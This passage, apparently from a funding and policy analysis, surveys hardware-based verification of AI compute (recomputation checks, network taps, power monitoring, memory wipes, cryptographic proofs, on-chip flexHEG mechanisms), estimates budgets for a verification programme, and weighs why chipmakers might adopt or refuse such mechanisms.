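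A strict comparison would also help protect model weights. A thief inside the company might try to smuggle the weights out by hiding them in small changes to the model's replies. If 2% of tokens could each take any of three values without looking suspicious, the replies would carry about 0.03 bits of hidden data per token. At a million tokens a second, leaking a 500-gigabyte file of weights would take about four years.

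### Training and cryptographic proofs

The DiFR experiments cover only inference. To check training, an operator could save copies of the model at intervals, and the trusted hardware could rerun the training between a randomly chosen copy and the next. Rounding errors are harder to handle in training because every step starts from the result of the last one, so small differences can grow. Training also takes more computation to repeat than inference does. Rerunning 1% of the 17-day example would occupy 100 trusted chips for 17 days.

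Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in verifying inference first and warns against putting most technical and political effort into it. Inference checks suit an agreement that stops all training. Training checks are arguably harder to build, but they would let some training continue within agreed limits, which governments and companies may find easier to accept. A donor who funds only inference checks could end up with good equipment but no agreement to use it for.

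Cryptography might eventually remove the need for trusted hardware. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Anthropic released a research prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. It lets a provider prove, without revealing the weights, that a declared model processed a request. On a model with about 400 billion parameters, an ordinary processor could check the 19-megabyte proof in 17 seconds, but making the proof took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the prompt. Proving one request in 100 would therefore use nearly as much GPU time as processing every prompt.

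FlashProve also needs a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. None of 192 replies generated in the usual way matched that version's first choice at every token, so providers would have to change how they serve the model or accept a looser check. Recomputation currently takes far less computing than FlashProve, but it requires both sides to agree on hardware they trust.

### Power readings and memory wipes

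Power monitoring could reveal whether supposedly idle chips are training AI models. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's current for 23.4 hours with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current. A program learned what permitted work looked like, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything else, without needing examples of forbidden training.

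Kimpson then tried five ways of disguising training. The program flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing training, disguised or not. When training alternated with inference, a continuous monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. This is encouraging, since only seven months earlier Ansari had judged that recognizing deliberately disguised training still needed engineering.

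False alarms would be a problem on a large cluster. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably. At that rate, 10,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a secret frontier run would repeatedly trigger alarms on hundreds of chips.

The more serious weakness is the recording the monitor learns from. If the operator leaves out idle periods, the mistake is obvious because the monitor then signals an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip is idle. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training as normal. It may then miss later training without raising any alarms on permitted work. An inspector should therefore supervise the recording, and could use recomputation to check what the chips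 were doing during it.

Another way to disrupt hidden training is to wipe the machine's memory. The half-trained weights have to be stored somewhere between sessions, and erasing every memory in the machine would destroy them. To verify the erasure, an inspector's device fills the memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen pieces. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that can return every piece has no room left for the old contents. The operator might cheat by storing the random data on another machine, so the inspector has to disconnect other cables or require responses faster than another machine could send them.

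Filling an H200's 141 gigabytes of memory would take about three seconds over a 400-gigabit link. Filling 30 terabytes of server drives at the same speed would take at least ten minutes, so a daily wipe would take up about 0.7% of the server's working time, plus the time needed to reload the declared model. That looks acceptable, provided inspectors can be sure that nobody has hidden an extra drive in the server.

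### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Amodo is piloting network taps combined with DiFR on a rack of H200s. It is also working on ways to hash packets, analyse power use and wipe memory. The pilot should test problems that don't arise in a study of DiFR alone, such as packets the tap misses. A 400-gigabit link can carry about 33 million ordinary packets a second, so a tap that missed one in a million would leave 33 gaps in the record every second. An inspector would need to know how many gaps to expect from an honest site before treating them as evidence of cheating.

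Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed with H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which acts as a party trying to cheat, has authority over the technical test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. This is better than asking the builders to judge their own work. It also provides adversarial testing that donors would otherwise have to pay for, though Lucid's testbed can't include every design that needs it.

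Amodo's account describes both set-ups but gives no measurements. It is evidence that teams can obtain and connect the equipment, but not that the equipment would catch a determined operator. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a LessWrong post by David (in Somerville), concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. David claims no expertise and relied heavily on AI agents for research, but the conclusion fits the published experiments, which test separate parts on small systems. David expects that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Working equipment would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

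### Comparison with mechanisms on the chip

| | On the chip | Outside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Months for some firmware, years for new silicon | Can go into existing data centres once the equipment works |
| Chipmaker's help | Usually essential | Not needed for taps or power sensors |
| Smuggled chips | Location checks and licences may still work | The equipment stays behind |
| Undeclared chips | Only licences would restrict them | No coverage |
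| Privacy | A certificate can reveal only a total | Trusted hardware has to handle prompts and weights |
| Likely attack | Steal a key or break an enclosure | Add a hidden cable or corrupt a reference recording |

The clearest advantage of equipment outside the chip is speed. Chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take years to replace older ones, whereas a tap works with chips already in use. Power sensors and taps could also monitor chips made by Huawei, which has no reason to adopt an American security design.

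Recomputation still depends partly on chipmakers. DiFR works best when the trusted hardware uses the same type of GPU as the operator. To check a cluster of Nvidia chips, a foreign government would probably have to trust a few Nvidia chips of its own. Buying the chips independently and testing them would help, but the government couldn't easily inspect their secret designs.

Privacy is harder to protect when the verification equipment is outside the chip. The inspector may see only a pass or fail, but somebody still has to load valuable weights and users' conversations onto the trusted hardware, which gives thieves another target. The operator would probably insist on keeping that hardware in its own building, and the inspector would want seals and cameras around it. A flexHEG certificate avoids copying the weights, but only if both sides trust the guarantee processor.

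Outside equipment is easier to protect physically. A tap and its hashing processor produce very little heat, so they could go in a sealed box like those that protect banks' cryptographic keys. But the operator can bypass the box with an untapped cable, a radio link or a drive carried in by hand. Like network cards, taps between racks also miss traffic inside a rack, but one rack of 72 GPUs would take more than six years to complete the example run.

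For chips outside declared sites, the two routes can't replace each other, because a licence could deter a smuggler and a tap couldn't. Neither does anything about hidden chips that need no licence. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how Plan A, a proposed US-Chinese agreement, would address this gap. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would have to prove what code they ran. Plan A would eventually combine these checks with software on the chips that would let either government halt them.

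### What Amodo chose to build

Amodo received its first funding in this field in 2024, for flexHEG work, and now builds equipment that fits around existing chips. Its engineers can buy servers, attach taps and measure what happens without waiting for a chipmaker to change a product. This suggests that outside equipment is currently easier to make progress on, at least for a small independent company.

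One company's choice is limited evidence, though. Amodo works for governments, philanthropists and others, so its projects partly reflect what clients want. Demand also changed in July 2026, when leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification*, a job advertisement, invites applications from software, firmware and electrical engineers as well as governance researchers, which suggests the company expects more work than its current staff can handle.

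The field is still small. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes its builders as a small group of engineers. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop held in May by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, according to the recap *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Their subjects ranged from recomputation and power sensors to cryptographic proofs, so probably far fewer people work on any one of them. Publicly funded projects may soon compete for the same engineers, since Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to accelerate verification technology.

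The move is also consistent with further work on flexHEGs by Amodo's engineers, since a later guarantee processor would need much of the same software to record traffic, choose samples and allow for rounding errors. If the pilot works, chipmakers could reuse that software. If cheats defeat it because taps reveal too little about what happens inside the GPU, that would be a good reason to fund the slower work on the chip itself.

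## Money spent so far and what a larger budget would buy

Most of the publicly recorded grants for hardware-enabled mechanisms come from a single round in late 2024, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $4.1 million for flexHEG projects, slightly more than the $1 million to $4 million it had expected to give. Later funders have published much less about who received their money. Several people have proposed programmes costing tens of millions of dollars.

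### Grants and calls since 2024

Three donors backed the 2024 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was to give $2.7 million, the non-profit Future of Life Institute $1 million and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. All of Tallinn's money was for companies, and all of the institute's was for universities and non-profits. Three companies (Amodo, Earendil and TamperSec) were to receive about three quarters of the total. These sums are recommendations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some of the grants might not be made.

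The round slightly exceeded its upper estimate, so the applications were probably at least as good as the organisers had hoped. But this is weak evidence that the field could have used much more money, because the organisers didn't say how many applicants they rejected or how much those applicants asked for.

Longview Philanthropy's 2025 call offered $2 million to $10 million and closed in June 2025, but its web page names no recipients. In a later summary, Longview says that it directed over $50 million to all its causes in 2025 and helped start the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms. The six grants it describes from its public fund went to policy work and to research on AI's capabilities and effects. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, though people considering a gift of more than $100,000 can ask for the report on one of them, the *Frontier AI Fund*, which supported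 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. A donor of that size should ask what the 2025 call paid for before funding similar work.

Longview also considered seed funding for a focused research organisation (FRO), a time-limited non-profit that would have built working flexHEGs within two to three years. The seed grant would have been $2 million to $10 million. The budget for the whole call was in the same range, so a large seed grant would have left little for other projects. The FRO probably doesn't exist. Nobody appears to have announced its launch, and in 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wrote that no organisation had a mandate to make AI verification technology ready for use.

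ARIA, the British funder behind the flexHEG reports, has more money but broader aims. *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists an active project called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification" at the universities of Manchester and Birmingham, under a scheme that initially gives up to £500,000. Despite its title, the project may have little to do with governing chips. ARIA groups it with mathematical approaches to verifying and controlling AI systems, so it may be about proving that AI software runs correctly on a given device.

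A larger ARIA programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate with one another and check one another's claims. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered £100,000 to £3 million per team. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs webinar 1* confirms that hardware security is eligible, so a team developing a tamper-resistant enclosure could have applied if it showed a use for AI agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* also lists 14 exploratory projects that came before the main call, none with a title about governing AI chips.

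The British AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for general AI safety research and has no publicly known award for hardware verification. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the institute should join existing verification projects before the government launches its own. He acknowledges that his company would benefit. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and any hardware grants it has made would add to the sums in the table.

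| Programme | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 flexHEG round | Earendil, for two projects | $1,342,000 |
| 2024 flexHEG round | Amodo | $1,229,000 |
| 2024 flexHEG round | University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| 2024 flexHEG round | TamperSec | $461,000 |
| 2024 flexHEG round | Oregon State University | $271,000 |
| 2024 flexHEG round | Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
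| 2024 flexHEG round | Mila and the Center for AI Safety | $51,000 |
| Longview's 2025 call | Not public | $2 million to $10 million offered |
| ARIA opportunity seed | Universities of Manchester and Birmingham | Up to £500,000 initially |
| ARIA Scaling Trust | Teams working on AI agents; hardware security eligible | Nearly £50 million in all |
| AISI Challenge Fund | No known hardware award | £50,000 to £200,000 per project |

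If Longview awarded what it expected to, donors and ARIA have put about $6 million to $15 million into the hardware projects in the table. The 2024 round would pay about 14 people for one year at $300,000 each, with nothing left for equipment.

### The $30 million programme

*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an IFP essay by Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes spending about $30 million over three years to build a complete flexHEG prototype at technology readiness level 5 or 6. Industry would then turn the open design into products.

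The money could go to a DARPA-style programme, in which several teams compete with different designs, or to a focused research organisation (FRO), which would put everyone in one organisation. The programme would explore more designs, but the FRO would probably move faster. Ammann and Dalrymple warn against a disconnected set of academic grants, which they expect to produce slow work with little relevance to the newest chips. Their warning applies to part of the 2024 round, which split about $1 million among four American universities.

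The field is small enough to favour a single organisation, at least at first. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that optimistic. Ten competing teams would have five specialists each, probably too few to cover chip design, firmware, cryptography and machine learning.

Dalrymple came up with the flexHEG, so he isn't a neutral judge of how much funding it deserves. The essay doesn't break down the $30 million, but it argues that chipmakers and AI companies lack the incentives to build the technology in time by themselves. This argument is more convincing for treaty verification, which has few paying customers, than for protecting model weights.

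### IFP's consortium

IFP's 2026 plan also covers equipment outside the chip. It responds to the July 2026 appeal in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to pace AI development. The plan would create an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office. The consortium would set technical goals and deadlines, make grants and coordinate shared equipment.

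Its testbeds would contain AI hardware that research teams could open, alter and break. IFP considers access to such hardware a major bottleneck. One advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. AI companies and cloud providers would contribute some of the machines.

The consortium would also offer prizes for narrow problems, such as working out from power readings whether a data centre is training a model. Another prize might reward faster cryptographic proofs of AI work. The industry-funded ZPrize competitions are a good precedent. They paid out over $4 million for speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Average gains ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, with a 150-fold gain in one category. After a tenfold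 improvement, a proof from Anthropic's FlashProve would take 7 to 9.5 times as much GPU time as processing the prompt. That is still a lot of computation, but it would be practical for checking a small sample of requests.

A more ambitious contest would give each team its own cluster of under 1 megawatt. The teams would make mock agreements, such as a promise to run models but not train them, and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This would be a harder test than a demonstration run by the people who built the equipment, though IFP accepts that no contest could match a real intelligence service.

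IFP doesn't estimate the cost of this contest, but the hardware could cost more than everything else in the field. The GPUs in a 72-GPU rack use up to 1,200 watts each, or 86 kilowatts in total, so about eight racks would fit under the 1-megawatt limit with some power left for other components. At $3 million a rack, five teams would need $120 million of hardware with eight racks each, or $30 million with two each.

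The last step would be a pilot data centre that combines the separate devices and shows whether they can work together at an acceptable cost. IFP expects this to take several attempts.

Government money for the plan is still uncertain. IFP recommends new research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), and compares them with Project Vela, which DARPA's predecessor ran to verify the 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty. The NSF could fund verification without a new appropriation, because it has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a scheme for research organisations that work on problems universities and companies can't easily solve.

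But *AI Forge*, the current joint programme that DARPA runs with the NSF and CAISI, funds work on understanding models' behaviour, controlling models and making them robust to attack. None of these areas covers verification hardware. The agencies plan to revise the programme's guide every six months, so they could add it.

Philanthropists could start the consortium without the government, but IFP thinks government involvement will probably be crucial, partly because rival AI companies may not cooperate closely without it. IFP concedes that American leadership could make foreign governments trust the technology less, but it prefers starting quickly to waiting for international support. Starting quickly seems reasonable for early prototypes, but foreign engineers would need to examine a device meant for a treaty much earlier than one meant for export controls.

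### A three-year budget

Neither proposal includes an itemised budget, so the table gives a rough one based on people and equipment. If a person costs $300,000 a year, including salary, benefits and overheads, 50 people cost $15 million a year. A new programme couldn't hire them all at once, so the table assumes 20 people in the first year, 35 in the second and 50 in the third. Rack prices use IFP's lower figure, and the other quantities are illustrative guesses.

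| Item | Assumption | Three-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 105 person-years at $300,000 | $31.5 million |
| Laboratory servers | Ten at $400,000 | $4 million |
| Rack-scale systems | Two at $3 million | $6 million |
| Prototype parts | $2 million a year for boards, enclosures and small test chips | $6 million |
| Outside attackers | Two teams of five people for two years | $6 million |
| Chips destroyed in tests | 100 at $34,000 | $3.4 million |
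| Prizes | About as much as ZPrize paid out | $4 million |
| **Total before a pilot site** | | **$60.9 million** |
| Pilot site | Eight racks, plus $6 million for installation, power, networking and sensors | $30 million |
| **Total with a pilot site** | | **$90.9 million** |

Without the pilot site, spending would be about $15 million in the first year, $22 million in the second and $24 million in the third. The total depends most on the assumed salary. AI companies and chipmakers compete for many of the same engineers, and at $500,000 a person the total without the pilot site would rise to about $86 million.

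At the same prices, $30 million is probably just enough for one integrated prototype. Twenty people would cost $18 million over three years. Five servers, one rack and the same allowance for parts would bring the total to $29 million. The remaining $1 million would pay for about three person-years of outside attacks, which is very little for a device that a state might try to defeat. A donor funding the Ammann and Dalrymple programme should probably either fund testing separately or expect the design to cover less.

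The $61 million version could fund on-chip and off-chip work at the same time, along with independent teams to attack both. The extra $30 million for a pilot site would mainly buy evidence about problems that appear only at scale, such as taps missing packets between racks or sensors reacting to ordinary maintenance.

Even eight racks would leave some questions about reliability open. If each of their 576 GPUs had its own enclosure and none raised a false alarm in a year, engineers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one false alarm per 190 enclosures per year. That would rule out a rate of one in 100, roughly the most owners might tolerate. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would require the same site to run for more than five years without a false alarm.

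### Staff, hardware and applications

In its third year, this programme would employ as many people as the whole field has now, by IFP's estimate. Most of those people already have jobs, so the field would need to roughly double in three years. The turnout at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, held alongside a major computer-security conference, shows that there are people to recruit, though many would need to learn about either AI data centres or hardware attacks.

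Recruits could come from companies that make payment terminals, key-storage modules or games consoles, because their engineers already design devices to resist tampering by their owners. Longview looked for FRO founders with this kind of industrial experience. Leaders are likely to be harder to find than junior engineers. Longview was prepared to offer up to $10 million to start an FRO, so if no suitable team came forward, finding founders may have been a bigger obstacle than funding.

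AI may reduce the number of programmers a project needs. IFP cites experiments in which Anthropic's models outperformed people on some AI research tasks. Similar models could write much of the firmware and analysis software. Teams would still need people to fit sensors, build enclosures and test them with physical attacks.

Hardware is a more immediate limit for universities. The University of Southern California's $512,000 grant would buy one $400,000 server and leave enough for about four and a half months of one person's time. The four universities' grants together would cover about a third of a rack. Renting GPUs is cheaper and works for some software, including Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program, but a cloud customer can't open the server, install a tap or replace the firmware.

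Shared testbeds would greatly reduce each team's hardware costs. Six teams sharing one rack would each pay $500,000, and loans from industry could cut that further. Teams would still need some hardware of their own, because an enclosure test may destroy a server that another team needs the next day. Hardware also goes out of date, so a programme should wait to buy racks until the prototypes are ready for them.

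Of the limits on spending, the number of good applications is the hardest for outsiders to measure. Amodo would like to see many more teams, each designing a complete system for checking specific claims. That would be valuable if the teams tried different methods, but several small teams could all build the same packet recorder. Prizes attract new entrants without making a donor choose among them in advance. However, small prizes provide no equipment or money at the start, so they favour teams that already have both.

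A donor who is unsure of a team could start with a small grant and make a second, larger one depend on meeting set targets. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* gives useful examples. The equipment should estimate computation from power use to within 10% of H100 benchmarks, and detect when someone moves GPUs without permission or sends too much data over the network. Lucid must also fix every high- or critical-severity vulnerability that the attackers find.

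Up to about $10 million a year, the main constraint seems to be access to hardware, since several existing teams could make good use of a rack they can't afford. From there to about $25 million, the main constraint is probably a shortage of experienced staff and founders. Above that, most of the extra money would buy racks, some of which AI companies may be willing to lend. These thresholds are rough and would change if a well-led FRO started or several large security companies entered the field.

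### How long the work takes

Published timelines measure different things, and some of them are goals that a funder set for its applicants.

| Goal | Time | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence on existing chips | Within a year | Petrie's 2024 estimate, if the chips have the necessary security features |
| Prototypes of flexHEG components | 12 months | Target set by the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
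| Working flexHEGs | 2–3 years | Target set by Longview for the proposed FRO |
| Complete flexHEG prototype at level 5–6 | 3 years | Ammann and Dalrymple's estimate, with about $30 million |
| Full set of on-chip mechanisms | 1.5–4 years | CNAS's estimate of technical effort at leading firms |
| Chips with built-in flexHEG hardware replace others in frontier work | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne's estimate |
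| On-chip mechanisms become widespread | 5.5–8 years | Ansari's estimate |

Ansari's range builds on CNAS's, so the two don't independently confirm each other. Petrie and Aarne's range is similar but covers one particular design.

The 12-month target was very ambitious. It called for components at level 6 or 7, whereas Ammann and Dalrymple allow three years for a complete device to reach level 5 or 6. Part of the difference is that a complete device is harder to build than a component, but the tamper-detection experiments published in 2025 were still at roughly level 4.

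Amodo's work provides one of the few actual timelines. The company took about two years to go from its first funding in the field to its pilot of network taps, a retrofit that needs no help from the chipmaker. It changed direction during that time, so a team starting today might be faster. A pilot is still well short of a product that can withstand a determined operator.

Money can shorten some stages. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was willing to pay extra for projects to finish sooner, and asked applicants how they would spend money to save time. A team could, for example, build three enclosures in parallel and discard the two that leak heat or raise too many alarms. It could also collect a year's worth of false-alarm data in six months by monitoring twice as many chips. Testing more units doesn't show how a seal ages over five years, although heat and humidity chambers can give a partial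 answer.

Chipmakers fix a chip's design long before selling it, so a mechanism that requires new silicon has to wait for the next generation if it misses the current one. Finishing a working prototype a few months earlier may therefore get the mechanism to customers a whole generation sooner, or may not change the date.

### The cost of changing a product

The $61 million budget covers work up to prototypes and test results. A chipmaker would then have to add the mechanism to a product, check that it works with customers' software, and maintain it for as long as the chips are in use. Longview expects major chipmakers to do much of this work with their own staff and money.

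The engineering would cost little per chip if spread over many chips. Suppose Nvidia spent $100 million on a feature and sold 5 million chips with it, about half as many as it had shipped by late 2025. The feature would cost $20 a chip to engineer, or 0.06% of the H100's launch price. Adding a $100 part to each chip would cost more, at $500 million in total.

Lost performance could cost even more. If the feature made a $34,000 chip 1% slower, the buyer would lose about $340 of computing capacity, or $1.7 billion across 5 million chips. That is 17 times the assumed engineering cost, though Petrie and Aarne guess that data-centre owners would ordinarily accept a slowdown of this size. Chipmakers will therefore want a prototype's speed and reliability measured on a full rack before they adopt it, which is another reason for donors to pay for such tests.

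## Adoption by chipmakers

A mechanism built into a chip reaches customers only if the company that designs the chip includes it. Nvidia designs about half of all AI chips, and it has no obligation to adopt a mechanism just because a donor paid for the design.

### From a prototype to a product

In Ammann and Dalrymple's IFP essay, the $30 million programme ends with a working prototype and an open specification that the industry has agreed on, from which chipmakers would build their own versions. The table shows the steps at which an outside team would need a chipmaker's consent.

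| Step | What happens | Chipmaker's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A team runs the mechanism on a few machines | Needed only for altered firmware |
| Specification | Engineers write down exactly what the mechanism must do | Needed for undocumented parts of the chip |
| Integration | Designers fit it into a chip or its firmware | Essential |
| Testing | Testers look for faults and ways around it | Needed for chips not yet on sale |
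| Manufacture | The factory makes the chips and the maker records their keys | Essential |

A specification must define which messages the chip sends, which key signs them and what happens after a failure, in enough detail for two companies to build compatible versions. Anyone can write a specification, but one for a GPU refers to internal components that Nvidia keeps secret, so some of it will be guesswork without Nvidia's help.

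Integrating new hardware into a chip is slow. After settling the chip's main parts, designers work out the detailed circuits, simulate them and send the finished design to the factory. The first samples take months to come back, and fixing a mistake in the circuits can take months more. If the $30 million programme started in January 2027 and took its full three years, and designers settled the main parts two years before sale, chips based on the result would go on sale in 2032 at the earliest. A chipmaker that followed the work from the start could save some of that time by reserving space for a guarantee processor and loading its program later as firmware. This is a practical reason for Ammann and Dalrymple's advice to involve chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies throughout.

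Testing also has to cover the test ports that the factory uses to check each chip. If a port still works after the sale, an owner may be able to use it to change what the mechanism is supposed to protect. During manufacture, the maker either gives each chip a secret key or has the chip generate one, then records the matching public key. A maker that creates the keys could keep copies, so a foreign government would have to trust the maker or watch the process.

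Governance features added through firmware don't require chipmakers to redesign chips or manufacture new ones. According to AI Frontiers, location checks would probably need only a firmware update, because AI chips already have the hardware to communicate. Nvidia would still have to sign the update, and chip owners would have to install it.

### Longview's four paths

Longview Philanthropy's 2025 funding call described four ways that research outside the big chipmakers could help. Applicants had to choose at least one and explain how their work would influence the industry.

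One way to get chipmakers to adopt these mechanisms is to build something usable soon, perhaps through a company that sells to chipmakers, as TamperSec might with its enclosures. Longview was willing to give such companies grants without taking shares. It also strongly preferred open-source results, which a company may resist if it hopes to sell the design.

Another is a proof of concept that persuades chipmakers, AI developers or officials, such as the early location check on H100s. Nvidia announced its own version later in the year that Longview described the prototype, but this doesn't show that the prototype influenced Nvidia. Congress was already considering a mandate, which would have been reason enough for Nvidia to act.

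Donors can fund targeted research on questions that later developers will face, such as how often an enclosure raises a false alarm. This is probably their safest option, because the results stay useful even if chipmakers reject every current design.

The remaining option is to write software protocols for using the mechanisms. A protocol might define a signed compute total that auditors in two countries would both accept. Some of this work needs no new feature from the chipmaker if the chips can already attest to their identity.

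### What a chipmaker could gain

Some customers will pay for security features that verification also needs. One is confidential computing, which a bank or an AI developer might want when it uses someone else's data centre. According to NVIDIA's technical description, Fleet Intelligence takes its identity check from the company's confidential computing products. A feature developed for paying customers now supports export enforcement, and other mechanisms could spread in the same way. For example, the encryption in a flexHEG's interlock would also help protect model weights.

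Ammann and Dalrymple compare verification to the odometer, which let honest sellers of used cars prove how far a car had been driven. They argue that AI developers want to prove how they built a model, and that customers want to know they are getting the model they paid for. The comparison works well for those claims but less well for a training-compute total, which matters to a regulator or a treaty partner, though few customers would pay to see it.

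Google has a simpler motive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports, citing two sources, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks the location of its in-house chips across its data centres to guard against theft. Google designs the chips and runs the data centres, so it both pays for the tracking and benefits from it. This is good evidence that tracking is practical on a large scale when the operator wants it. It doesn't help much with treaties, because a foreign government would want more than Google's word about its own chips.

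Access to export markets may be a stronger incentive for companies that sell chips abroad. The US Commerce Department's November 2026 rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the rules would slow sales to customers who had already passed background checks, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval.

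By a rough calculation, such a promise could be worth up to $1,700 per chip at the H100's launch price, because a three-month licence delay takes up to 5% off the value of a chip with a useful life of five years. That is five times the cost of a 1% slowdown, so the buyer would accept a slightly slower chip that came three months sooner, but only if the Commerce Department did approve sites with the mechanism faster.

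Chipmakers may also accept a mild measure, such as a location check, to avoid a harsher one. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He plans a bill for 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify a licence before it could connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

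Nvidia announced its requirement for overseas cloud providers three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate about export controls. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, called the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift and said the requirement could address some of the lawmakers' concerns. The software had already been available for six months, so political pressure looks like the main reason for the timing.

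Nvidia can also pressure customers to comply. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The threat of losing that status could get them to comply even without formal penalties.

### Reasons to refuse

The engineering cost is a small part of what a chipmaker risks by adding a governance mechanism. If a feature cost $100 million to engineer and reduced sales of 5 million chips by 1%, the company would lose 50,000 sales, worth $1.7 billion at the H100's launch price. Evidence that customers will accept a mechanism may therefore persuade a chipmaker more than a cheaper design would.

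A mechanism that stops smuggling could also reduce a chipmaker's sales, since the company is paid even for chips that resellers later divert. At the same price, the smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $22 billion. Nvidia's loss would be much smaller if legitimate customers were waiting for the same chips. According to Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Epoch AI's estimate implies a far larger share, but it includes undetected smuggling, so it doesn't directly contradict Nvidia's statement.

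Nvidia's main public objection is security. In August 2025, Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in control for disabling a GPU would help hackers and destroy trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper chip as a warning because researchers found serious flaws in it and its back door made users distrust it. Nvidia noted that hospitals, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars use its GPUs. It accepted optional software that runs with the customer's knowledge and consent, but rejected the comparison between a kill switch and a phone owner's ability to wipe a lost phone.

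The objection is strong against remote shutdown. It has some force against offline licensing, because damage could follow if the regulator lost its signing keys. It is much weaker against a location check, because a signed reply to a ping can't switch anything off. Nvidia already controls a powerful key, the one that signs firmware for its GPUs, and customers trust the company to protect it.

The November 2026 requirement departs from Nvidia's earlier position. Overseas cloud providers will know about the software, but to refuse it they must give up Nvidia's newest chips or whatever else the company makes conditional on it. The software can't change a GPU's settings, however, so the requirement doesn't contradict Nvidia's opposition to kill switches.

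Suspicion of a hidden mechanism can hurt a chipmaker even if its chips don't contain one. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. The regulator attributed the claim to American AI experts. Nvidia denied that the chips had either feature, but a customer can't easily confirm that a secret design contains nothing hidden. Ammann and Dalrymple want an open design partly so that outside experts can look for back doors themselves.

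### Rival chips

Industry executives fear that tracking rules would put off foreign buyers. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that trade groups expect Chinese competitors to gain, and that new export rules could also hurt AMD and companies building data centres abroad, such as Microsoft and OpenAI. Dataquest's opinion piece *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes a similar argument and argues for giving the Commerce Department more money and staff for enforcement instead.

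Nvidia has little legal business left to lose in China. It has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The buyers it could lose are mostly in other countries. For now they would struggle to replace many Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, because Huawei's output is still small and China needs chips too. The risk of losing them would grow if Chinese manufacturing caught up.

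If Nvidia alone added an unpopular mechanism, buyers could switch to AMD, whereas a rule covering every American chipmaker would leave them no untracked American alternative. Each company might therefore find a common rule easier to accept than acting alone. However, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include both companies, opposes the rule, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

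Chinese chipmakers benefit from doubts about American chips. They might add a governance mechanism if their own government required it, for domestic control or as part of a treaty, but an American grant is unlikely to bring that about.

### Public doubts and a private assurance

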